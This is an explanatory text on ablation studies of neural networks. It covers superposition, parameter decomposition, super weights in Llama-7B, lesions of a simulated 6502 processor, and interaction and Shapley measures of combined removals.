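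Replacing attention heads with zeros or with their means can also have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the removed parts are weights, their mean is often already close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that overwriting weights with the mean of all of them did almost the same damage as zeroing them, though using the mean of a single row or column matched zeroing less closely.

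The methods also largely agree when whole circuits are removed. Their results in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) were within seven points of each other, but differed widely when the experimenters kept the circuit and replaced everything else. A replacement can also be partial, mixing the old value with the new, so a component can be removed by degrees. Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) found in *Built to Last* that partial, more lifelike injuries to a model of a moth's sense of smell had different effects from complete ablation.

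### One unit, several features

Choosing a good replacement value doesn't help much if the part to remove is badly chosen. A unit is an obvious choice because it is a distinct piece of the network, but it may not function as one.

A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved stroke or a word in French. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across several units. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as few features are present at once. In this arrangement, called superposition, one unit helps to represent several features.

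The smallest standard example has five features and two hidden units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use it as a test case. For an input x of five numbers, the network's output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

and training rewards it for reproducing x. The weight matrix W has two rows, one for each unit, and five columns, one for each feature. Each column is a point in the plane, and training often places the five points at the corners of a regular pentagon.

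If each column has length 1 and only one feature is present, at full strength, the sum before the bias is 1 for that feature's output, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the pentagon, and negative for the other two. A small negative bias cancels the neighbours' positive sums. Two units can therefore represent all five features.

Setting the first unit to zero leaves only the second coordinate of every column. The next table shows which output then gets the highest sum in two networks that differ only in the angle of the pentagon. Its entries are calculated for a perfect pentagon, not taken from Braun and colleagues.

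| Feature present | Feature 1 points along unit 1 | Pentagon turned by 18° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no signal at all | mistaken for 2 |
| 2 | recognised | recognised |
| 3 | mistaken for 2 | mistaken for 2 |
| 4 | mistaken for 5 | tied with 5 |
| 5 | recognised | tied with 4 |

Removing one unit harms three features in the first network and four in the second. But the two intact networks give identical outputs on every input, because rotating the pentagon does not change WᵀW. The features harmed by removing unit 1 therefore depend on an angle that does not affect the intact network's output.

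Rotating the pentagon doesn't change the network's outputs here because the hidden units pass on their sums unchanged. Most hidden units apply ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, so a rotation would change the outputs. Units might then be more natural parts than arbitrary directions. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested this in image-recognition networks by randomly rotating the units' outputs and deleting single directions from the result. Individual units mattered more to particular classes of image than random directions did, but the difference was small for accuracy over all classes.

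### Units that respond to one thing

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, describe a test of whether networks depend most on neurons that respond to only one kind of image. They and two colleagues ran the test for the paper *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). The four researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, one at a time and in groups, and compared the damage with how selective each neuron was. A "cat neuron", which is active only for pictures of cats, is highly selective. Other neurons respond to seemingly unrelated images, such as a burger, a giraffe and a house.

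In deletion experiments, a neuron's selectivity had little relationship to its importance. Deleting an easily interpretable neuron did no more harm than deleting a confusing one. A neuron's responses show which inputs activate it, but not how much later layers use it or whether other neurons supply the same information.

These results fit the evidence that single units matter to single classes. If a network distinguishes 1,000 classes of image, equally represented in the test set, removing a unit that matters only for recognizing cats can lower total accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Such damage was much easier to see in the digit network, which has only ten classes.

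Morcos and Barrett also compared networks that classify new images well with networks that had only memorised their training images. The memorising networks lost accuracy sooner as more neurons were deleted. Removing the same number of neurons can therefore damage two networks by different amounts, even if both perform well on their training images.

### Parts chosen so that they can be removed

In the pentagon network, removing a unit sets a row of W to zero and damages several features. Setting a column to zero removes one feature and leaves the other four unchanged. Columns are therefore much better parts to remove than rows, but they are easy to find only because the features are known in advance.

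Braun and colleagues developed a method for finding such parts when nobody knows the features. They call it attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components P₁, …, P_C of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

A list can be split into a sum in countless ways, so the method adds two more requirements. On any one input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output, and each component should be as simple as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect the output on inputs unrelated to the sky. Testing every combination of removals would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the ones that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the output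 on their own.

In the pentagon network, the method found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the five columns but were about 11% too short. A harder test used a network with 50 units that had to compute 100 functions of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), one for each input number. The method found a separate component for each function, even though the functions shared units.

Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they did not. The separation was incomplete because some components also helped compute a second function, and removing those caused larger errors when that function was in use.

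In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which only about 10,000 were in use. The model needs an average of 205 pieces at each position in a text.

This method uses ablation to define which pieces a model needs. The pieces that the model does not need at a given position are those that an experimenter can remove in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If two pieces cancel each other, both count as needed, because removing either one alone does damage even though removing both does nothing. If two pieces back each other up, at least one has to count as needed, because removing both does damage. The method favours short lists of needed pieces, so it leaves out the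 second. A piece can therefore count as unneeded even though it would do the job well if its partner were missing.

Training selects the pieces for their ability to withstand removal, so they can be expected to pass a similar test afterwards. When pieces classed as unneeded were partially removed at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 nats, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training computation. A deliberate search for the most harmful combination of removals is a harder test, and it moved the predictions 0.83 nats away from the original after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160. By the strict definition, some of the pieces classed as unneeded were therefore needed, although Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey doubt that complete resistance to such searches would be desirable.

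### Weights that do harm

Superposition affects connections as well as units. When many connections share a narrow channel, some pairs of features end up linked by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these links by removing them in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

Their model is a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it in terms of about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which is a product of several of the model's matrices. Each virtual weight directly links two things a person can name, such as a word fragment in the input and a possible next fragment.

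For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the fragment "IN", but the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions". That fragment never follows "IN" in the training text, so any influence the weight has on the prediction makes it worse. Turner and colleagues call a useless or harmful connection like this an interference weight.

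A weight's effectiveness here is an estimate of how much the predictions change without it, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is Δ measured by the average loss, so a harmful weight has a negative value. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model nearly always outweighed its effect. A weight's size was a poor predictor of its helpfulness. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and 12.7% had no effect.

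Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while increasing the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and 85% with an increase of 0.07 nats. The 30% that remain after the first cut still amount to 99 million weights, about 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing one virtual weight also does not correspond to any change in the original parameters, because each parameter contributes to a great many virtual weights. The cut therefore shows that many entries in this description of the model can be removed with little effect, but it is weak evidence that the model itself is redundant. Turner and colleagues suspect that a description built from different parts would need far fewer entries.

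## Why removing one part can destroy the whole behaviour

Turner and colleagues could cut 70% of the connections in their description of a language model with almost no effect. Some other networks fail completely when an experimenter sets a single weight to zero. Very small networks can fail this way for ordinary reasons that simple arithmetic can explain, so the failure alone doesn't show that the weight performs most of the computation or stores most of what the network has learned.

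### Parts in a chain

A network with one input, one output and three weights in a row computes

y = w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x.

If w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and w₃ = 0.5, the product of the weights is 3, so the network triples its input. Setting any one of the weights to zero makes the output zero for every input. Each removal eliminates 100% of the behaviour, and the three effects add up to 300%, so Δ can't measure each part's share of the behaviour. The size of the weight also makes no difference, since removing the 0.5 has the same effect as removing the 3.

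All three weights are necessary in this network, even though a network with a single weight of 3 computes the same function.

Retraining doesn't help if w₂ stays at zero, because the product is zero whatever the other two weights are. Training also leaves those weights unchanged, because it adjusts each weight according to how much the output responds to a small change in it. For w₁, that response is w₃ × w₂ × x, which is zero. The network therefore depends on w₂ and can't compensate for losing it, even though the task doesn't require w₂.

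If the experimenter sets w₂ to 1 instead of leaving a gap in the chain, the signal passes through that step unchanged and the network outputs x. Training can then raise w₁ to 6, which makes the network triple its input again.

Many modern networks have a built-in way around such gaps, called a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. With a skip connection around each of the three weights, the network computes

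y = (1 + w₃)(1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)x,

which is 18x for the same weights. Setting w₂ to zero now reduces the output to 4.5x, and raising w₁ from 2 to 11 restores it to 18x. The signal gets through, so the remaining weights have something to work with.

### One number used in many places

Suppose a network adds up a list by reading one number at a time. It starts with a total of zero and adds w × x at each step, where x is the current number and w = 1. For the list 4, 7, 1, 3, 5, the result is 20. Setting w to zero makes the result 0, because the network multiplies all five numbers by the same weight.

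A second network has a separate weight of 1 for each place in the list. It also gets 20, but setting its second weight to zero loses only the 7 and leaves 13. The two intact networks compute the same function on lists of five, but the one with fewer weights depends more heavily on each one, so removing a single weight can do great damage.

Neural networks very often use the same weights in more than one place. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, and language models apply them at every position in a text. An image network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over a 28-by-28 image uses each of the filter's nine weights at 676 positions. Designers of very small networks also share weights to save parameters. For example, one 57-parameter adder uses the same matrix in three places.

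An experimenter can separate the uses by setting the weight to zero at only one step. In the hand-built ten-weight network, unit A's input weight acts on both numbers. Removing it only when the first number arrives stops A from registering that number and lowers accuracy to 87.5%. Removing it only when the second arrives stops A from comparing that number with the first and lowers accuracy to 88.6%. Both figures assume a coin toss for ties. Removing the stored weight causes both failures and gives the 82.4% calculated earlier.

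### Parts that set the scale

Some weights are indispensable because they make a signal large enough to have an effect. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(w × z − 1), where z is 0.2 when some feature is present and 0 when it is absent. With w = 10, the unit outputs 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. With w = 0, it always outputs 0. The same happens with w = 4, because 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 is still below the threshold of 1. Removing 60% of this weight therefore does as much damage as removing all of it, even though z still distinguishes the two cases.

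Normalisation can spread such damage to parts the experimenter never touched. Many networks rescale the list of values passed between layers, often by dividing each value by the list's root mean square. For the list (100, 1, −1), the root mean square is about 57.7, so the second and third values become 0.017 and −0.017. Replacing the 100 with zero reduces the root mean square to 0.82, and the other two values become 1.22 and −1.22. These are about 70 times as large as the values the later layers were trained on.

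If the 100 is the same on every input, replacing it with its mean avoids this damage, as with the unit that always outputs about 5.

### When one wrong digit spoils the answer

Sometimes the scoring rule makes moderate damage look like total failure. A test of addition usually counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. The sum of two 10-digit numbers can have 11 digits, so if a network gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 11 right with probability p¹¹.

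| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 31.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 66% | 1.0% |

Suppose removing one component lowers a network's accuracy on single digits from 90% to 66%, which is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on whole answers, where every digit must be right, falls from 31% to 1%, as if the network had lost the ability entirely.

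The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't, because one wrong carry can spoil several digits. If all the errors fell on the same third of the answers, the network would still get 66% of whole answers right. Accuracy is therefore worth recording by digit as well as by answer.

### One weight among billions

The best-known example of a model depending entirely on one part is Llama-7B, a 2023 language model with about seven billion parameters. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, makes the model produce gibberish.

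Each layer of Llama-7B contains a block of ordinary units. The last matrix in this block, the down projection, adds the units' values back into the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. The model's super weight is one entry in the third layer's down projection, and it connects unit 7003 to position 3968 in the list.

Yu and colleagues located it with a single prompt. At position i in the text, the down projection computes its jth output as

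Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ,

where X holds the units' values and W the weights. If one value and the weight it meets are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum, and Yᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ. The researchers therefore looked for a layer in which both the inputs and the outputs of the down projection had a spike. The place of the input spike gives k, the place of the output spike gives j, and the two together identify the weight. They then set that weight to zero and repeated the search until the largest spikes had shrunk. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the model with the most, Phi-3-mini, had six.

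A control experiment kept the super weight and set 7,000 other very large weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight. In the table, perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing from for its next word fragment, so lower is better.

| Test of Llama-7B | Intact | Super weight at zero | 7,000 others at zero |
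|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word) | 73.5% | 0.5% | 69.9% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions, usually four options) | 75.3% | 39.6% | 74.8% |
| Winogrande (two options) | 70.0% | 56.1% | 69.1% |
| Average of seven tests | 70.1% | 35.1% | 69.2% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |

(ARC-Easy has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.)

The damaged model still scored well above the 25% expected from chance on ARC-Easy, so Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the damage when they describe its accuracy as no better than guessing. Guessing would score about 29% on average over the seven tests. Accuracy came close to zero only on LAMBADA, which has no options to choose from. The model could no longer generate text, but it evidently kept some of the information needed to choose between ready-made answers.

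### How the damage spreads

The super weight multiplies an already large value to produce an enormous one, which Yu and colleagues call the super activation. Skip connections carry the super activation through all the later layers at the same size and in the same place, whatever the prompt. Setting the super weight to zero reduced the super activation by 75%.

To find out how much of the damage came from losing the super activation, the researchers removed the super weight but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering some 42% of the loss, but perplexity remained very high at 721. In the published table, two of the seven tests returned to exactly their original scores, to two decimal places, while LAMBADA recovered only to 12.8%. Exact recovery would be surprising in a model still so badly damaged, so the average may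 be too high.

The other half of the loss plausibly arises because the model applies the super weight at every position in the text, while the super activation occurs at only one. Restoring that activation leaves the weight missing at every other position.

Without the super weight, the model's predictions shift towards very common words and punctuation. Across 500 passages, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose about fivefold and of a comma about tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, whereas the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

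The super activation is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry the difference between one prompt and another, and none of this suggests that the super weight stores the model's knowledge of winter. The activation seems closer to the large constant in the normalisation example, which later layers rely on, but in that case we would expect restoring it to have repaired more of the damage. Apple's 2025 summary, *The Super Weight*, lists how training produces such weights among the questions still to investigate.

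### Do all language models have one?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removals in ten models. In five, they removed the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections, which had no measurable effect.

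They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the comparison doesn't establish this because they picked the weights differently in the two groups of models. A search for spikes might have found super weights in the second group too. The result does show that size is a poor way to find super weights. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did nothing, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Yu and colleagues' control with 7,000 large weights also supports this.

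The new experiments also show that whether a behaviour counts as destroyed depends heavily on the test. The rule for 11-digit sums exaggerated the damage, while multiple-choice scoring hid most of the damage to OLMo-7B. Removing two super weights from that model raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on the multiple-choice test ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The researchers take the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the right option can still win even when the model gives all four an extremely low probability.

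Subramanian and colleagues then trained the largest weights of the two OLMo models while keeping everything else fixed. If the models' abilities resided in these weights, adjusting them might be an efficient way to teach a model something new. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. Most of the thousands of large weights can't be super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues listed only two for OLMo-1B. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that the largest weights are the best ones to adjust.

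Removing larger parts can cause similar collapses. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) examines models whose layers contain many blocks of units, called experts, but use only a few at a time. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. The three experts also produce extreme values in their down projections.

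*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B falls into repetitive loops when one position is removed from the list of values passed between its layers. At every point in the text, that position holds a value up to five times as large as the next largest, and it appears to be a constant that the network has learned. Removing the position with the largest values from Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, only slightly reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Networks with similar abilities can therefore differ in whether they depend on a single position.

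### A microprocessor with three games

Removing a part may not reveal what it does, even when the removal destroys one behaviour and spares others. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I.

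In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display faults have a damaged video card. She has correctly identified a necessary part, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording tested 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, in a simulated processor. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on and started three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as lost if the processor failed to draw its first frame.

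| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.

About 44% of the transistors are therefore necessary for all three games, and the causes described above help explain why so many are. The processor has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out, so its circuits form a chain. It uses the same circuits for instruction after instruction, in every game. The scoring is also all-or-nothing, so a single early error that prevents the first frame counts as the loss of the whole game. The same rule can hide damage, because a fault that appeared only in the second frame would count as harmless.

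Forcing a transistor on also means choosing a particular replacement value. A transistor that is nearly always on in normal use will seem unimportant, while one that is usually off may send false signals to everything connected to it.

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game. They look the most informative, and a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading".

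Suppose that, of the three games, only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction while starting up. A transistor needed for that instruction will then appear to be specific to *Donkey Kong*. But any other game that uses the instruction would also fail without the transistor, and a version of *Donkey Kong* written without the instruction would still run. "Necessary for this game" accurately describes the experiment, but it describes the transistor only in terms of the three tests the researchers chose.

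The same caution applies to the digit network, where removing unit 12 mostly caused errors on 1, 4, 7 and 9. The unit may detect some stroke or blank area that helps distinguish those digits, but we can't tell which one from the list of failures.

### In defence of lesions

Jonas and Kording thought that lesions could reveal much more if researchers controlled the task more closely. If the processor had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, for example, the failures would have pointed to the circuits for that operation. Such control is extremely difficult in an animal, since even simple behaviours involve many processes at once, but it is often easy in an artificial network. The ten-weight network illustrates the benefit. Removing the weight from A to itself produced a narrow wedge of errors, which is exactly what one would expect if that weight subtracted the first number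 from the second.

Some defenders of lesion studies reply that the studies' main contribution has been to divide mental abilities into smaller components, rather than to locate functions in the brain. *From Action to Cognition*, which discusses how the brain reuses its regions, makes this argument. If one injury impairs reading but not speech, and another impairs speech but not reading, the two abilities must differ in something they require, even if neither has a region to itself. By this reasoning, the 186 transistors do show that the three games don't all use the same operations when they start up.

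Lesions also provide evidence about causes that recordings alone cannot. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) makes this case for brain injuries, but adds that if damage to X is sufficient to impair Y, other kinds of damage may impair Y as well. In the chain of three weights, losing any one produces the same zero output, so an observer who saw only that output could not tell which weight was missing.

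Researchers also dispute whether a lesion can prove that a region is necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) quotes an older argument that it never can, since damage in one place can prevent healthy circuits elsewhere from working normally. The paper itself holds that the inference can be sound when the effect of the damage doesn't change over time or differ between individuals. It also asks whether a region is still "necessary" if the patient recovers once other circuits have adapted. This difficulty is easier to avoid in an artificial network, because its weights don't change until somebody retrains it.

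Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using artificial networks to test whether neuroscientists' methods work. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this for lesions, in direct response to Jonas and Kording. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. It learned the game only modestly, averaging 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

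Each neuron and each connection was removed separately. Removing the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage, but removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did little harm.

Removing one connection can destroy a network's behaviour even when removing the whole unit it feeds changes nothing. Let the output of a very small network be z − u, where z is a useful signal between −2 and 2, and u is a unit that receives a constant +5 through one connection and −5 through another. The two cancel, so u is normally zero. Removing the −5 connection raises u to 5, which makes the output negative on every input and destroys the behaviour. Removing the whole unit leaves u at zero, so the output stays the same. The −5 connection is necessary only because it cancels the +5.

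In line with this explanation, Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the most critical contributions in their network to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. They agree with Jonas and Kording that removing every part separately gives a biased picture. But they attribute the bias to removing only one part at a time, and argue that lesions are still worth making if experimenters also remove parts in combination.

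## Removing several parts together

Removing parts one at a time can't distinguish an idle part from one with a backup, because the backup is still in place when the part is removed. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to remove the part and its backup together.

### Either part, or both

A hypothetical network has to answer "yes" whenever a certain signal is present. Two of its parts, P and Q, each output 1 if the signal is present and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" if P + Q is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, one active part is enough, as in the logical operation OR. If it is 1.5, both must be active, as in AND.

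Performance here is the share of signals that the network detects, so both intact networks score 1. The interaction between two parts i and j compares the damage from removing them together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}).

| Network | Without P | Without Q | Without both | I(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
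| AND | Δ = 1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

Removing one part at a time would never make the OR network fail, so an experimenter who did only that could easily conclude that the network uses neither P nor Q. In the AND network, each part would seem to account for the whole behaviour. The positive interaction in the first row indicates redundancy, and the negative one indicates that the network needs both parts. For example, A's two output weights in the ten-weight network have an interaction of +25 points.

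A negative interaction can also arise when one connection drives a unit that would spoil the answer and a second connection holds that unit at zero, like the +5 and −5 that cancelled each other out. Removing only the second connection destroys the behaviour (Δ = 1), while removing only the first or removing both has no effect (Δ = 0 in each case). The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as for AND, even though this network works without the two connections. The three separate effects are therefore worth reporting along with I.

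Some software reverses the sign of the interaction score. For example, candle-mi subtracts the intact network's accuracy from the damaged network's, so damage is negative and a redundant pair gets a negative score. Fakhar and Hilgetag also use negative numbers for redundancy, because they start from the parts' contributions rather than the damage caused by removing them. Running a program on the OR network is a quick way to check which convention it follows.

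### Interactions that come from the measure

The OR and AND networks are identical except for the threshold. If an experimenter measures the score P + Q − threshold instead of counting correct answers, the difference between them disappears.

| Score when the signal is present | Intact | One part removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR network | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| AND network | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

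In both networks, removing one part lowers the score by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction in the score is zero. P and Q contribute to the score independently, and the interactions of +1 and −1 appear only when the threshold turns the score into an answer. In the OR network, either part is enough for the right answer, so the two are redundant for the answer but not for the score.

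Limits on accuracy can also produce interactions. A network that chooses between two equally common answers will usually get about half of them right even when it has lost all useful information. Suppose its accuracy falls from 100% to 60% when either of two parts is removed and to 50% when both are. The effects are 40, 40 and 50 points, so the interaction is −30. But removing both parts could hardly have lowered accuracy by 80 points, so this result is weak evidence about whether they work together. The code comments in candle-mi call this a "ceiling effect" because the damage has reached its maximum.

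Even without such a limit, parts that fail independently can have a nonzero interaction. If removing either part spoils a random half of the answers, removing both leaves a quarter of them right. The effects are 50, 50 and 75 points, so the interaction is −25. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero, because removing each part halves the accuracy whether or not the other is present.

If an interaction measured in accuracy keeps its sign when measured in the loss or the gap between scores, it is better evidence about the network than an interaction that appears only in accuracy.

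### How many removals there are

In a network with n parts, there are n ways to remove one part and n(n − 1)/2 ways to remove two. Each part can be kept or removed, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of removed parts, including the empty set, which leaves the network intact.

| Parts | Single removals | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 65,536 |
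| 32 | 32 | 496 | about 4.3 billion |
| 51 | 51 | 1,275 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

A laptop can test a 16-unit network with every possible subset of units removed. With 32 units, testing every pair is still easy, but testing every subset takes a lot of computation. With 51 units, testing every subset is infeasible.

Removing parts in pairs doesn't reveal every kind of redundancy. If three parts can each do the same job, removing any one or two of them has no effect because at least one remains. The damage appears only when the experimenter removes all three.

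### A sweep through small recurrent networks

The ablation tool in candle-mi removes each unit and each pair of units in turn from the recurrent networks in *AlgZoo* and calculates the interaction scores. A full sweep, including one run of the intact network, takes 137 runs for a network with 16 units and 529 for one with 32, the largest size in the collection. The library's developers report that it loaded all 6,960 network files in *AlgZoo*.

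The documentation for version 0.1.14 of candle-mi offers this sweep as an example and lists the 16-unit network with 432 parameters among the models it supports, but gives no effects or interaction scores for that network. Those results would be a useful starting point because nobody has managed to explain the network, and testing its 120 pairs would take little compute. The automated test of the pair sweep only checks that a two-unit network produces one pair with the right unit numbers, and doesn't check the interaction score.

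For the hand-built ten-weight network, the whole sweep can be done on paper. The following figures are calculated from its weights.

| Removed at every step | Accuracy, coin | Accuracy, ties to "first" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 68.75% | 87.5% |
| Unit B | 68.75% | 50% |
| Both units | 50% | 50% |
| Interaction, in points | 50 − 31.25 − 31.25 = −12.5 | 50 − 12.5 − 50 = −12.5 |

In the last column, the tie rule makes B look four times as important as A, but it doesn't change their interaction. Because candle-mi reverses the sign, it would return a score of +0.125, which its code comments describe as a ceiling effect.

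That interpretation would be wrong here. On three quarters of the inputs, the network needs only one of its two units, A on half of these inputs and B on the other half. On the remaining quarter it needs both. With the inputs 3 and 2, for example, A has to store the 3 and B has to signal that the second number is smaller. The same happens for −3 and −2, with the roles reversed. On these inputs, removing either unit or both leaves the two scores tied, which loses half a point on average, so the interaction is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½. Since the interaction is zero on the other inputs, it averages −0.125 over all inputs, or −12.5 percentage points.

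The network therefore behaves like AND on a quarter of its inputs, and its parts don't interact on the others. In a larger network, a pair of parts could be redundant on some inputs and jointly needed on others, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Recording the interaction separately for each input, or at least for each kind of input, avoids this.

### Sharing out the credit

A set of 16 units has 120 pair interactions, so one may want to summarize them with a single number for each unit. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise fairly among its participants.

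Imagine removing every part of a network and putting the parts back one at a time, in some order. Each part changes the performance by a certain amount when it returns, and that amount depends on which parts are already there. A part's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. If V(K) is the performance of the network with only the parts in K present, the Shapley value of part i among n parts is

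φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(K ∪ {i}) − V(K)] / C(n − 1, |K|),

where the sum runs over every set K that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |K|) is the number of such sets with the same size as K. Dividing by this number gives every size equal weight.

For two parts there are only two orders.

| Order of return | OR: P adds | OR: Q adds | AND: P adds | AND: Q adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
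| Q, then P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the OR network, the behaviour returns when the first part is put back, and in the AND network when the last one is, but the averages are the same. We can find the shares without calculating these averages, because the Shapley value gives interchangeable parts equal shares, and all the shares add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every part removed. P and Q are interchangeable in both networks and the difference is 1, so each gets one half.

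Unlike single removals, which give zero for both, the Shapley value distinguishes a part with a perfect backup from a part that never changes the performance, whatever else is present. It is positive for the first and zero for the second. But it doesn't show whether the network would still work without P, and so whether P is necessary. Determining that still requires the interaction or the separate effects.

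The brake gets +½ and the driver gets −½. Adding the driver before the brake destroys the behaviour, and adding the brake afterwards restores it. Adding them in the opposite order changes nothing. The two values add up to zero because the network does equally well with both connections or with neither.

Averaging over all orders does not remove the bias caused by ties either. In the hand-built network, A and B each get 25 points if a coin flip breaks ties, but A gets 6.25 and B gets 43.75 if ties go to "first".

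### The Space Invaders network again

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single removals with Shapley values in their *Space Invaders* network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons receive a compressed description of two successive frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way a laser shot is moving. Six others each represent a possible action, and the network takes the action whose neuron is most active.

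Removing a neuron meant disabling all the connections into and out of it. After each removal of a single neuron or connection, the network played 512 rounds of 16 games, with no further training.

To calculate the Shapley values, the researchers had to remove parts in combination. There are far too many possible orders of 19 neurons to try them all, let alone 51 connections, so they drew 1,000 random orders of each and measured how the score changed as each part was removed. They tested about 70,000 different damaged networks. Using more orders gave consistent values.

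The two methods agreed that most parts contribute very little, but they disagreed about which neurons matter. (Negative numbers are the labels of input neurons.)

| | Single removals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neuron | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that reduce the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | from 0 to itself | from 0 to itself |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | hardly matters | strongly negative |

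Neuron 0 represents doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing the self-connection made neuron 0 overactive, so it overrode the other actions, and the player stood still and was shot. Also removing the connection from −4 eliminated the input that made neuron 0 overactive, and the score recovered.

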